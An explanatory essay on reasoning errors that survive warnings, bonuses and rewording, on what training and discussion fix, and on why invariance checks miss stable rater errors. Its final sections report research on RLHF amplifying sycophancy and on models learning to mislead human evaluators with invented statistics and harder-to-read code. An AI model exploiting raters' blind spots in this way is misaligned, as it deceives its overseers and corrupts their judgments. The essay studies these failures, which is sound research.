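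Overconfidence could also explain why the bonus had so little effect, since students who are already sure of their answer have little reason to spend extra time looking for another method. On a scale from 0 to 7, students rated their confidence at 6.2 on average for the Cognitive Reflection Test and 5.3 for the base-rate problems, and the ratings hardly changed with the size of the bonus.

These results would have surprised many specialists. The researchers asked 45 economists and 23 Harvard students with some training in the field to forecast them. On average, the forecasters expected the small bonus to improve performance by about 25 percent over the flat fee, and the large bonus to improve it by another 25 percent.

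### A five-minute explanation

Wim De Neys's group in Paris has had much more success by explaining the answer. *From bias to sound intuiting* (Boissin, Caparos and colleagues, 2021) used a text of a few lines that gives 5 cents as the correct answer, mentions that many people think it is 10, and works out the total for both prices to show that only 5 cents fits. The researchers deliberately left out algebra, shortcuts such as "it's half of what you think", and any comment on the participant's own answer.

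In a preliminary test with 104 people, 21 percent solved the bat-and-ball problem. After reading the explanation, 68 percent solved a new problem about a banana and an apple, whose answer they could not have copied from the text. This gain of 47 percentage points is at least twice the gain from the hint "10 cents is not the answer" in other samples.

Two larger experiments used the two-response procedure, with eight seconds for the first answer and no limit for the second. Participants typed their answers to several problems with new objects and numbers. Halfway through, the trained group and the control group solved the same two or three problems, but only the trained group read an explanation after each one.

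| Group | First answers correct, before and after | Final answers correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, trained (39 people) | 11 and 41 percent | 14 and 48 percent |
| Experiment 1, control (45 people) | 12 and 23 percent | 17 and 27 percent |
| Experiment 2, trained (47 people) | 8 and 54 percent | 15 and 63 percent |
| Experiment 2, control (43 people) | 5 and 11 percent | 6 and 12 percent |

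First answers improved almost as much as final ones. Among the people who improved, about three quarters of the correct final answers followed a correct first answer. Most of those who understood the explanation could soon apply it within seconds, so the training did not mainly teach people to distrust "10 cents" and work the problem out.

In the first experiment, 44 percent of the trained group stayed mostly wrong from beginning to end, as did 32 percent in the second. The explanation may still have made some of them less sure of their answers. In the second experiment, before training, people in the trained group who gave a quick wrong answer were about 5 points less confident than on problems without a lure. After training, the gap was about 30 points. In the control group, it rose only from about 5 to 12 points. The first experiment showed no significant effect of this kind, so the result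 needs repeating. If it holds, such a large drop in confidence would help people decide which answers to check.

In *Adieu Bias*, Franiatte, Boissin and colleagues (2024) explained the bat-and-ball problem, the error in the Linda problem and a form of base-rate neglect to 70 of 147 French-speaking volunteers. Averaged over the three tasks, the trained group's correct first answers rose from 38 to 83 percent and its correct final answers from 52 to 84 percent. The control group hardly improved, ending at 39 percent for first answers and 44 percent for final answers. After training, 16 percent of the trained group were still mostly wrong, compared with 56 percent of the control group.

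These figures look better than those of the earlier experiments partly because the participants started from a higher level. Almost all had a university degree, and 95 of the 147 had seen the bat-and-ball problem before, though excluding those 95 did not change the researchers' conclusions. The problems were also multiple choice.

The base-rate task was also much easier than the mammogram problem. In one example, a study includes 996 writers and 4 construction workers, and participants are asked whether a randomly chosen person who is strong is more likely to be a writer or a construction worker. The sensible answer is "writer", because strength would have to be 249 times as common among construction workers as among writers to make the two equally likely. People can choose that answer without calculating anything.

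Franiatte and colleagues point out that trained people kept doing well on control problems, where the first impression is correct, so they had not simply learned to reject whatever came to mind. But on the base-rate task, always choosing the larger group gives the right answer to every problem, whether or not the first impression is correct. The training may have taught some people only that rule, and not how to weigh a base rate against evidence.

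### What carries over and what fades

Boissin and colleagues also gave people problems that the training had not covered. In one, a runner passes the person in second place, and people had to say what place the runner is now in. (The answer is second, though "first" comes to mind.) In another, 4 carpenters make 4 chairs in 4 hours, and people had to work out how long 40 carpenters need to make 40 chairs. The trained group improved no more than the control group on these problems, or on simple arithmetic with no tempting wrong answer.

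Within its narrow range, though, the training taught more than how to halve the lure. Suppose a bat and two balls cost $2.60, and the bat costs $2 more than the two balls together. One ball costs 15 cents. The lure is 60 cents, and someone who has only learned to halve it will say 30 cents. Correct final answers to such problems rose from 15 to 42 percent in the trained group and from 6 to 14 percent in the control group. The people who had benefited from the training gave fewer halving answers than before, so if anyone started to halve blindly, it was the people who had not benefited.

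Two months later, 34 of the 47 trained people from the second experiment came back. Most of their gain had lasted, but some people had slipped back. Their final answers had been 12 percent correct before training and 66 percent just after it, and were now 52 percent correct. Their first answers had gone from 6 to 58 and then to 40 percent. Among the 22 who had benefited from the training, the share of problems answered wrong both times had risen from 8 percent just after it to 28 percent. A second round of explanations raised the whole group to 70 percent on first answers and 75 percent on final ones. Even the nine people whom the first training had not helped now got about two fifths of the problems right.

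*Boosting debiasing* tested repetition more fully with 120 English-speaking adults and the same three tasks as the French study. Franiatte and colleagues report that the first session raised correct first answers by 42 points and correct final answers by 44. A second session within a week increased the benefit and extended it to almost everyone, and the effects persisted after two months. A conference poster by Franiatte, Boissin and colleagues (2024), *Boosting Debiasing*, reports similar lasting gains from animated videos instead of written explanations.

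### Arguments from other people

An experimenter's explanation may persuade people by its reasoning or because the experimenter obviously knows the answer. *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014) reports a test of whether the reasoning is enough by itself. In it, 42 students in Paris answered the three problems of the Cognitive Reflection Test and, after each answer, read a short argument that another participant had given. Students who were wrong read an argument for the right answer in 40 cases and switched to it in 18. Students who were right read an argument for the tempting wrong answer in 35 cases and never switched.

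The same asymmetry appeared with a logic problem. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people say that nobody can tell, because they aren't told whether Linda is married. Of 166 people who gave this wrong answer, 65 changed their minds after reading an argument like the one above, and 62 of those could then explain why. People who had been very confident in the wrong answer were about as likely to change their minds as the rest.

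To test whether the argument had persuaded people merely by sounding clever, the researchers altered the problem so that the same argument no longer worked and "cannot be determined" became correct. Only one of the 26 people who had chosen that answer gave it up, so people were responding to the argument's logic.

Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017), in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, compared arguments with other kinds of influence on the same problem. They told some people that 45 of 50 earlier participants had answered "yes". None of the roughly 60 people with the wrong answer who saw only a majority's vote changed their answer, whether the majority was for "yes" or against it. When the experimenters said that "yes" was correct, 39 percent switched, and adding an argument raised this to 78 percent. Only 7 of the 22 people who accepted the answer on the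 experimenters' word alone could give a complete argument for it, compared with 25 of the 40 who had also read one.

A good argument can also stay persuasive as it is passed on. In another experiment by Claidière and colleagues, people who had been convinced by an argument wrote their own version for the next group to read, and so on through eight generations. The arguments were as persuasive at the end as at the beginning. People seem to have rebuilt the argument each time instead of memorizing it. Fewer people accepted incomplete arguments, but 18 of the 26 who did then wrote a complete one.

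### Someone has to know why

Discussion gives people more chances to explain and object than a single printed argument does. Claidière and colleagues put 226 students in Lyon into 12 groups of 11 to 25 people. Everyone worked alone for about five minutes on either the bat and ball problem or the problem about Linda's marriage. People in six groups then talked with their neighbors, while those in the other six could only look at their neighbors' answers. Talking greatly sped up learning, but looking did not speed it up. Right answers spread through discussion even in groups where only 2 of 14 or 3 of 24 people had started with them. One discussion group started with no right answers and still had none at the end.

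Small groups show the same pattern, though they sometimes find an answer that no member had found alone. In an experiment with students in Neuchâtel, Trouche and colleagues found that 22 percent solved the marriage problem alone and 63 percent after discussing it in groups of three to five. All 11 groups with a member who had solved it alone ended up correct, as did 3 of the 11 groups without one. Among French ten-year-olds given three arithmetic problems, most groups with a correct member succeeded, as did about a quarter of those without one. Some of the difference may reflect ability, since groups with a correct member probably have stronger members in general.

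On one of the children's problems, about the profit from buying and selling a stamp several times, 5 of the 13 groups with a correct member still got it wrong, and the more confident children often won the argument. Psychologists who study groups call a problem demonstrable if someone who has solved it can show the others why the solution is right. That person needs the ability, time and motivation to do so, and the others must know enough to follow. Many adults don't know enough to follow arguments about base rates. Trouche and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Stanovich and West in which arguments for the textbook answer to base-rate problems were no more convincing than arguments against it. They note that experts long disagreed about these problems, and that nobody can be expected to discover Bayes' rule in a conversation.

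*Reasoning and Argumentation*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, concludes that discussion improves performance when group members share a goal but have different opinions. If they all give the same wrong answer, they have no disagreement to discuss.

Specialists overestimate how much money helps, but they underestimate how much discussion helps. In six studies, Mercier, Trouche and colleagues (*Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*) asked people to estimate how well individuals and groups would do on the Wason task. Most, including specialists, expected too little from groups. In an earlier experiment that Trouche and colleagues describe, 70 to 80 percent of participants solved this task after discussing it, compared with 10 to 20 percent working alone.

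### The remedies compared

The remedies differ in how well they work and in what somebody has to know in order to use them.

| Remedy | What somebody has to know | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Nothing about the answer | Small and inconsistent gains |
| Seeing other people's answers | Nothing about the answer | No gain beyond that from more time |
| Payment for correct answers | How to mark the answers afterwards | More effort, little more accuracy |
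| Natural frequencies | The figures, but not the answer | Many more people right, most still wrong |
| Hint | That the lure is wrong | Moderate gains on the bat and ball |
| Discussion | The answer and the reason for it, in at least one member | The group usually adopts the right answer |
| Explanation | The answer and the method | About half or more right, on that kind of problem |

To pay raters a bonus only for correct answers, an employer has to find out which answers are correct. An employer who can't do that could pay for time spent instead, but time has little to do with accuracy on these problems.

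The more effective remedies generally require someone to know the correct answer already. The main exception is presenting probabilities as natural frequencies. Someone still has to recognize that the judgment depends on a base rate, so this format helps only with errors of a known kind.

A company that knows its raters make a particular mistake could spend a few minutes teaching them to avoid it and repeat the lesson every month or two. But training on one mistake doesn't protect against others, so the company would need a separate lesson for each, and it can only write lessons about mistakes it already knows of.

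### Are people only missing a lesson?

One could object to calling these illusions persistent, because training works. If a few minutes of explanation are enough for most people to answer correctly and quickly, then people who have been taught no longer have the illusion, and everyone else may just not have been taught. An error can persist despite warnings and bonuses without being a fixed limit of the mind, as illiteracy does.

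Boissin and colleagues argue that most people have the necessary competence and fail to use it, and the data on the bat and ball largely support this. A five-minute explanation could hardly teach algebra to someone who had never learned any, so it must draw on what people practiced at school. This also means that most people had already had plenty of instruction in the method but didn't see that this problem called for it. The explanation helped them see this, but only for this kind of problem.

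The objection applies less well to people who stay wrong after several explanations, although few do after repeated training. It is also unclear whether trained people stop feeling that "10 cents" is right or only stop giving that answer. Claidière and colleagues suspect that the wrong answer often still feels right, so people have to reconstruct the reason each time they want to convince themselves again. The trained participants who answered correctly within eight seconds, while also remembering a pattern, had little time to do so. But the training studies measured answers and confidence, not whether "10 cents" still felt right.

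The Moses illusion is a harder case for the objection. People already know about Noah, so training could only teach them to check every name, and Fazio's fact-checkers still missed most errors. But none of these training studies tested the Moses illusion, so better practice might help. Base-rate neglect is an intermediate case. A short lesson works when people only have to notice which group is larger, but that doesn't show it would work for the mammogram problem, where they also have to combine three figures correctly.

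Most people can overcome the bat-and-ball error with help, and it persists mostly because they don't find the solution on their own. Where no one can give that help, it matters little in practice whether the error comes from a missing lesson or a fixed limit. If the people who write a training course share their raters' mistake, the course will teach that mistake.

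## Why can a judgment stay the same under every presentation and still be wrong?

An invariance check is appealing because it doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but it measures only the part of a rater's error that changes with the presentation. Error that stays the same under every presentation can be very large and still not show up in the results.

### The part of an error that cancels

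Suppose a rater scores an output with content x under presentation p. The score has four parts:

score(x, p) = T(x) + b(x) + d(x, p) + ε

T(x) is the score the output deserves. The stable error, b(x), is the part of the rater's mistake that is the same under all the presentations in the audit. The presentation-dependent error, d(x, p), changes with the presentation. The noise, ε, such as a slip of attention, would vary even if the rater saw the same page twice.

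The auditor now shows the same content under two presentations and subtracts one score from the other:

score(x, p₁) − score(x, p₂) = d(x, p₁) − d(x, p₂) + ε₁ − ε₂

Subtracting one score from the other removes both T(x), the score the output deserves, and b(x), the error that stays the same under every presentation. The check therefore works without an answer key, but it can't detect b(x). An output that deserves 4 out of 10 and gets 8 twice gives a difference of zero, and so does an output that deserves 8 and gets 8 twice. Adding more presentations doesn't help, because b(x) drops out of every pair. Averaging the scores reduces the noise but leaves the sum of T(x) and b(x), which the auditor can't separate.

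Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, uses a nearly identical model for panels of judges, with a lasting bias and fresh noise for each judgment. Some organizations run what Kahneman and colleagues call a noise audit, in which several people judge the same cases to find out how much they differ. Arbuzov points out that whatever the judges share cancels in these comparisons too. Two panels that share a bias even agree more than they otherwise would, so a test of agreement makes them look better. If twelve judges are so alike that their biases correlate at 0.9, averaging their scores cuts the noise to 29 percent of one judge's but removes bias only about as well as 1.1 independent judges would. (These figures follow from assumed values. Nobody has yet estimated the biases of a real panel with this model.)

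Psychologists who design tests make the same distinction with the words "reliability" and "validity". A reliable measure gives the same result each time, and a valid one measures what it is supposed to measure. Bathroom scales that always read three kilos too high are reliable but not valid. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) tested two small language models that scored 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. One gave identical scores for 97.3 percent of the answers, and the other did so for 92.3 percent. But their scores correlated at only 0.275 and 0.340 with the average of nine human annotators, who agreed with one another almost perfectly. The more consistent model also scored the answers 23 points higher than the humans did, on average. Repeating an identical input is a very mild test, so the high consistency mostly means that the models' output had little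 randomness.

In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI judges change their verdicts when they should, which an invariance check does not measure. They had seven judges decide whether scientific claims went further than their evidence, and then edited the claims. When an edit changed only the format, tone or word order, the verdict should have stayed the same, and it did in 94.5 percent of cases. Other edits strengthened the claim, for example by deleting a hedge or replacing "this basin" with "all basins", and human annotators had confirmed that the result overreached. These edits should have changed the verdict, but did so in only 31.9 percent of cases.

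Chen and colleagues also prove that neither of these rates limits the other, since one can construct a judge with any pair of values. They compare the worst case to a thermometer welded to one reading, which would pass every test of invariance. Their second test changes T(x) in the formula. If the score stays the same when T(x) changes, b(x) must have changed by the opposite amount, so this comparison can expose a stable error. But someone must know that the deserved score has changed.

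### Five versions and eleven raters

Few errors would survive many rewordings if a person's answer to each version were independent of the others. Suppose people get 70 percent of reworded bat-and-ball problems wrong. With independent answers, the chance of getting five versions wrong in a row would be 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent. For fifty versions, it would be about one in 56 million.

The errors aren't independent, though. When Raoelison and De Neys gave people 50 versions, 61 percent were mostly wrong throughout. If the same people fail nearly every version, the share who are wrong on all five stays near 61 percent, and adding more versions would barely lower it.

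Their results also show that a consistent answer is only weak evidence of a correct one. Suppose an auditor keeps the 52 participants whose answers stayed the same and discards the ten who changed theirs because they caught on partway. Of the 52, 14 are right, or 27 percent, compared with 23 percent of all 62 on the first problem. Selecting for consistency therefore raises the chance that an answer is right by only about four percentage points.

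More raters can make matters worse. If 61 percent of all raters are wrong in this lasting way, and an auditor picks 11 at random and goes with the majority, the majority is wrong with probability

Σ C(11, k) × 0.61ᵏ × 0.39¹¹⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 6 to 11, ≈ 0.775

which is between 77 and 78 percent of the time. With 101 raters it would be wrong about 99 percent of the time. A vote exaggerates whatever most people already think, so it helps only if more than half of them are right. With just 62 participants, the true share of lasting errors could plausibly lie anywhere from 49 to 72 percent, and at the bottom of that range a vote would be close to a coin toss. It would still not be much use.

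### Picking the best of what passes

So far the auditor has only looked for errors. An optimizer also chooses among outputs, favoring those with the highest ratings. The table shows five invented outputs, with noise left out. The check flags any output whose two ratings differ by more than one point.

| Output | Deserved score | Stable error | Presentation-dependent error | Rating under presentation 1 | Rating under presentation 2 | Check |
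|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 0 | none | 7 | 7 | Passes |
| B | 5 | 0 | +4 under presentation 1 | 9 | 5 | Flagged |
| C | 4 | +4 | none | 8 | 8 | Passes |
| D | 6 | 0 | +3 under presentation 2 | 6 | 9 | Flagged |
| E | 8 | −3 | none | 5 | 5 | Passes |

Without the check, an optimizer that used presentation 1 would pick B, which deserves a 5. The check removes B and D, whose high ratings depended on how the auditor presented them. Of the three outputs left, C has the highest rating, although it deserves the lowest score of all five. E is the best output and passes the check, but it comes last because raters consistently undervalue it, as they might a correct answer that looks wrong.

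These numbers make the check look worse than it usually is, because it happened to replace a poor winner with an even poorer one. Normally it should help, because it removes one source of inflated ratings. But all the remaining inflation is stable error, so repeating the check on the winner will only produce the same rating.

The more outputs there are to choose from, the more raters overrate the winner. Arbuzov points out that when all the outputs are equally good, picking the highest score means picking the largest error. Suppose N equally good outputs all pass a perfect check, and the stable errors in their scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. On average, raters overrate the winner by about 1.5 points if N is 10, 2.5 points if N is 100 and 3.2 points if N is 1,000. If the outputs differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real and the overrating is smaller.

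Adding judges with similar tastes reduces the overrating only up to a point. In Arbuzov's example, judges score 20 equally good AI models. One judge overrates the winner by 2.09 in log-odds, a way of writing probabilities that has no upper limit. Ten judges with unrelated tastes reduce this to 0.66. Ten judges whose tastes correlate at 0.9 reduce it only to 1.07, and adding more such judges can't bring it below 0.89.

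Selection can also go on for many rounds. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyzes a system that keeps whichever candidate scores best when every candidate is really slightly worse than the current version. Some candidates still look better by luck, so the system reports a gain with every change it adopts while its real performance falls. The errors in that model are noise, so a test on new items reveals the decline. If the gain came from a stable error of the raters, it would show up again in any new ratings from the same people. Experiments would be needed to measure how often training on human ratings actually finds such errors.

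### Does any error survive every presentation?

None of the three illusions keeps its full strength under every presentation. Hardly anyone accepts the wrong prices for the bat and ball when asked about them as a fresh question. Underlining and capitalizing the false name removes most errors in Moses-type questions, and showing people a table of past outcomes nearly eliminates base-rate neglect.

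So b(x) depends on which presentations the auditor has tried, not only on the rater and the output. An error that looks stable may turn out to depend on the presentation once the auditor tries another. No list of presentations is complete, so no audit can establish that an error is stable under every possible presentation. If a presentation may contain any text, then a full explanation of the right answer counts as one, and hardly any error is stable, but only someone who already knows the answer can write that explanation.

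The three illusions differ in whether an auditor who doesn't know the answer would happen to try the presentation that works, which is what matters in practice.

An auditor has a fair chance of catching a wrong answer to the bat-and-ball problem because the problem states two conditions the answer must meet. Without knowing the correct answer, anyone can put the rater's answer into each condition and give the result to someone else as a new question. This check requires written conditions, which most outputs that raters judge, such as essays or advice, don't come with.

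To find a false premise, the auditor could emphasize each name and important word in turn. That would take perhaps five versions of the Moses question but hundreds of versions of a two-page output. It would also produce false alarms, since emphasis can make people suspicious of correct words. To catch base-rate neglect, the auditor has to recognize that the judgment depends on a base rate and then find the figure. An auditor who also neglects base rates probably won't think to look for one, because 80 percent looks like a complete answer.

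Even the right presentation may not reveal the error. In the meta-analysis of diagnostic-test problems, people solved 4 percent of problems stated in probabilities and 24 percent of those stated in counts. If everyone who can solve the probability version can also solve the count version, about one rater in five would go from a wrong answer to the right one. About three in four would be wrong on both, though some of them might give two different wrong answers, which would also reveal an error.

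The auditor then has to decide which answer to believe. Suppose a rater answers five versions of the mammogram problem, giving 80 percent for the four that use percentages and 8 percent for the one that uses counts. An auditor who goes with the majority will discard the only correct answer. The auditor also can't assume that the unusual presentation is the better one. Hard-to-read print made people doubt their answer about Moses, but it also made some of them doubt a correct answer about Switzerland. The auditor can still use a conflict to see that at least one answer is wrong and where to spend time, but someone has to settle it by other means.

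### When a changed judgment is reasonable

A judgment can pass an invariance check and still be wrong. Passing isn't strictly necessary for a judgment to be right either, although a good rater generally shouldn't change a judgment just because the wording has changed.

Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, distinguish logical equivalence from information equivalence. Two descriptions are logically equivalent if each is true whenever the other is. They are also information equivalent if a listener can learn nothing relevant from which one the speaker chooses. A cup with water at the halfway mark is both half full and half empty, but people more often call it half empty if it used to be full. Someone who hears "half empty" can therefore reasonably guess that the water has gone down.

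The choice of wording can also carry information about quality. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people reported on a research team that had succeeded in 30 of 50 projects. They were more likely to mention the successes if the team was otherwise impressive, and the failures if it wasn't. A manager who gives more money to a team described as having "30 successes" than to one described as having "20 failures" is therefore responding to a real hint about what the speaker thinks. In the formula, T would then depend on p as well as x, and the check would wrongly count a sensible inference as an error.

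Many people defend such differences when they see them. McKenzie and colleagues asked people to rate ground beef described as "85% lean" and then as "15% fat", and 45 percent gave two different ratings. The researchers then put the descriptions side by side, explained that only the wording differed and let everyone revise their ratings. Only 15 percent of all participants did. Those who had given different ratings thought, on average, that doing so was slightly more reasonable than unreasonable. This judgment also persists when people are asked again, but it isn't an illusion in the same sense as "10 cents", because nobody, on reflection, defends the view that $1.00 is a dollar more than 10 cents.

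The defense doesn't cover audits in which a program chooses the wording at random. The choice then carries no information, so a rater who reads something into it is mistaken about that output, even if the habit is a good one in conversation. An auditor could tell raters that the wording is random, but they may still read something into it.

People who are good at reading between the lines may do worse on an invariance check. *How syntax promotes stereotypes* (Holmes, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 1,593 people in total. In the first, about half of the participants read that girls do just as well as boys at math, and the other half read the same sentence with the groups swapped. Both versions describe equal performance, but "as well as boys" makes boys the standard. People who were better at working out what such wording implies were also more likely to say that the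 group used as the standard was naturally better at math. Their inference about what the writer believes may well be sound, but it doesn't justify adopting that belief, since the sentence described the groups as performing equally.

Some judgments also have no single right answer. McKenzie and colleagues give the example of someone who values a hat at somewhere between $10 and $20, with no exact figure in mind. Similarly, a rater may find one output clearer and another more thorough, without a settled view on which quality matters more. A rater who chooses the clearer output today and the more thorough one tomorrow, after the auditor has swapped their order, breaks no rule of good judgment.

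Auditors can also change a claim's content without noticing. Chen and colleagues had a language model pad claims with neutral filler, and it added phrases such as "as is well known" and "in practice", which assert things the evidence hadn't established. For 67 percent of the first batch of padded claims, most of the human annotators said the padding had changed how much the sentence claimed. A careful judge who noticed the change and answered differently would have failed the check. Telling the model to avoid such phrases didn't work, but a program that rejected any padding that contained a phrase from a fixed list brought the figure down to 11 percent.

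The three illusions are still errors despite these objections, because the questions involved have definite answers. But the objections do mean an auditor should treat a changed judgment as a reason to look more closely, not automatically as an error.

### Consistency checks on AI models

Researchers use similar checks on AI systems, often because there too nobody can say what the right output would be. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed them for systems that outperform people at a task. They tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that no human can beat, on positions without pawns, where rotating or mirroring the board makes no difference to the game. In rare cases the program's estimate of a player's winning chances changed by as much as 69 percent. At least one of the two estimates must have been badly wrong, but the check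 doesn't show which.

They also tested more than rewording by asking GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, to forecast events and checking whether its probabilities obeyed simple rules. For example, the probability that something happens and the probability that it doesn't should add up to one. By their threshold, GPT-4 seriously broke this rule for 10.9 percent of questions, gave clearly different forecasts for paraphrased questions in 12.5 percent of cases, and violated Bayes' rule in 58.8 percent.

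Checks like these can catch some errors that rewording can't, because they compare answers to different questions, and the stable errors in those answers may not cancel out. A forecaster who puts every probability 10 points too high will fail the first rule, since the answers for an event and its opposite will add up to 120 percent. The rule won't catch a forecaster who puts the event 10 points too high and its opposite 10 points too low, because those answers still add up to 100 percent. Someone who answers 50 percent to every question passes all three checks without knowing anything about the events.

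A system can also improve on one check without becoming more consistent in general. Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to work out the opposite question before answering. Serious violations of the first rule fell to 2.9 percent, but the number of questions with inconsistent answers to paraphrases rose from 13 to 18 out of 104. That increase is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that the improvement carried over to paraphrases.

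A follow-up, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), treats a system's probabilities as betting odds and measures their inconsistency by how much profit a gambler could guarantee by betting against them. Nobody can guarantee a profit against a perfectly consistent forecaster, but anyone who knows more about the events can still expect to win.

Rewording questions exposes many inconsistencies in a language model's answers. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that paraphrasing changed whether the answer was correct for up to 23 percent of questions, and that up to 47 percent of sets of paraphrases contained conflicting answers. Auditors of language models should include this test because it is easy to run.

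In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) had language models answer each science or trivia question once with their most likely answer and 15 more times with some randomness. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. Among models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger ones made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. As models get better, a growing share of their errors may therefore be ones that can't be found by asking again.

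Tan and colleagues also tested a detector that treats varied answers as a warning sign. Given one wrong and one right answer, it picked out the wrong one 82 to 92 percent of the time when the error was inconsistent, but only 36 to 54 percent when the error was self-consistent. Guessing would give 50 percent. The detector could do worse than guessing because self-consistent errors by definition never vary, while some correct answers do.

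The two models compared seldom shared these errors. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Some of that is because Llama3.1-70B is much larger and stores more knowledge, but it suggests that a different model can often expose errors that repeating the question misses. A second person is less useful as a check on human lures. Nearly everyone who gets the bat-and-ball problem wrong says "10 cents", so a second rater who also gets it wrong will almost certainly agree with the first.

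## Can AI systems trained on human approval find such errors?

Training an AI system on human approval could lead it to make errors that its raters consistently miss, even if nobody intends this.

1. Raters make some errors that stay the same under every presentation an audit tries.
2. A system can produce many different outputs, and some of them trigger these errors, so raters score them higher than they deserve.
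3. Training or selection makes high-scoring outputs more common, whatever earned them the score.
4. The system ends up making more of the mistakes that its raters miss, although no one set out to mislead them.

The psychology experiments support the claim that stable errors exist. Most people who worked through 50 versions of the bat-and-ball problem kept choosing the intuitive wrong answer. But researchers picked that problem because people fail it, so it is a poor guide to how often raters make lasting errors on ordinary outputs. Training is meant to make high-scoring outputs more common, and few would dispute that it does. The disagreement is over whether wrong outputs get the top scores, and whether raters would make the same errors if they checked those outputs again.

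### How training amplifies an error

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) mathematically analyzes sycophancy, the tendency of an AI system to agree with a user's mistaken belief. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training on approval, raises the reward while penalizing the system for drifting too far from where it started. In an idealized version, training multiplies the probability of each output by e^(βr), where r is the output's reward and β is how strongly training favors high-reward outputs, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.

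Suppose that a share p of the outputs contain some error, and that each of these earns Δ more reward than each of the others. After training, the share with the error is

p × e^(βΔ) / (p × e^(βΔ) + 1 − p)

If 10 percent of outputs contain the error at first and the error raises an output's score by one point, the share rises to 23 percent with β = 1 and to 69 percent with β = 3. If the error lowers the score by one point, the share falls to about half a percent with β = 3. So the same training can spread an error or nearly remove it, depending on which outputs raters prefer. If the share starts at zero, it stays there, because this kind of training can only amplify errors that the system already makes occasionally.

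Picking the top-rated of many outputs has a similar effect and can turn a rare error into a common one. If 1 percent of outputs contain an error that raters score above everything else, the top-rated of 10 outputs contains it about 10 percent of the time, and the top-rated of 100 about 63 percent. Shapira and colleagues show that even when raters usually prefer correct answers, strong optimization can shift outputs toward wrong ones if a few wrong answers score extremely high.

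Extreme scores can also favor the truth. Suppose raters compare corrections with answers that agree with the user. Nine out of ten corrections are clumsy, and raters prefer the agreeing answer by 60 to 40. The tenth is so clear that they prefer the correction by 999 to 1. The result for a standard reward model depends on the average log-odds in favor of agreeing, which is 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 6.907 ≈ −0.33. Training would then favor correction, although raters chose the agreeing answer in most comparisons.

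Shapira and colleagues measured how often rewards favor the error by adding a user's wrong suggestion, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The answers that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger set increased agreement with the mistake on those prompts and reduced it on the rest.

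These scores may not reflect a cognitive error. A rater may prefer the more supportive answer without believing it. That preference is questionable, but it isn't an illusion. Shapira and colleagues also suggest that some raters share the user's misconception. They conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the people who write the prompts also rate the answers. A shared misconception would be a good candidate for a stable error, because rewording an answer doesn't change what a rater believes about the subject.

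### Wrong answers that became more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the argument on human evaluators. The researchers trained two small language models, one to answer questions about long stories and the other to write programs, and asked people to judge outputs from before and after the training. For the story questions, 35 experienced readers from the freelance marketplace Upwork had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right, with the story and the model's argument in front of them. For the programs, ten computing students had ten minutes each per program and could write and run their own tests.

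For the story questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, a general one trained on people's preferences between chatbot answers and a specialized one trained on people's judgments of arguments about such stories. For programming, they used a rule that rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

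| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8 and 48.2 percent | 46.7 and 70.2 percent |
| Stories, specialized reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9 and 58.5 percent | 41.0 and 65.1 percent |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3 and 45.7 percent | 29.6 and 47.9 percent |

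The outputs were hardly more correct after training. With the specialized reward model, evaluators were wrong 58.5 percent of the time on a choice between two answers, which is worse than chance. Depending on the task, 71 to 90 percent of evaluators got worse, so a few gullible people can't explain the result. Evaluators also earned more for correct judgments and spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model, which rules out lack of effort as an explanation.

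The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more plausible. In one case it supported a wrong answer with made-up statistics, which an evaluator cited as a reason to agree. Its programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of those tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models misled people far less often.

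These errors were probably not stable. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (several thousand words), far more than most people can read in three minutes, and the reference answers came from people who had read them without a time limit. Simply giving evaluators more time would probably have exposed many of the errors. Wen and colleagues let each evaluator see a question only once, because people might judge it better the second time. That was sensible for their purpose, but it means they didn't test whether the errors would persist when a question was presented again.

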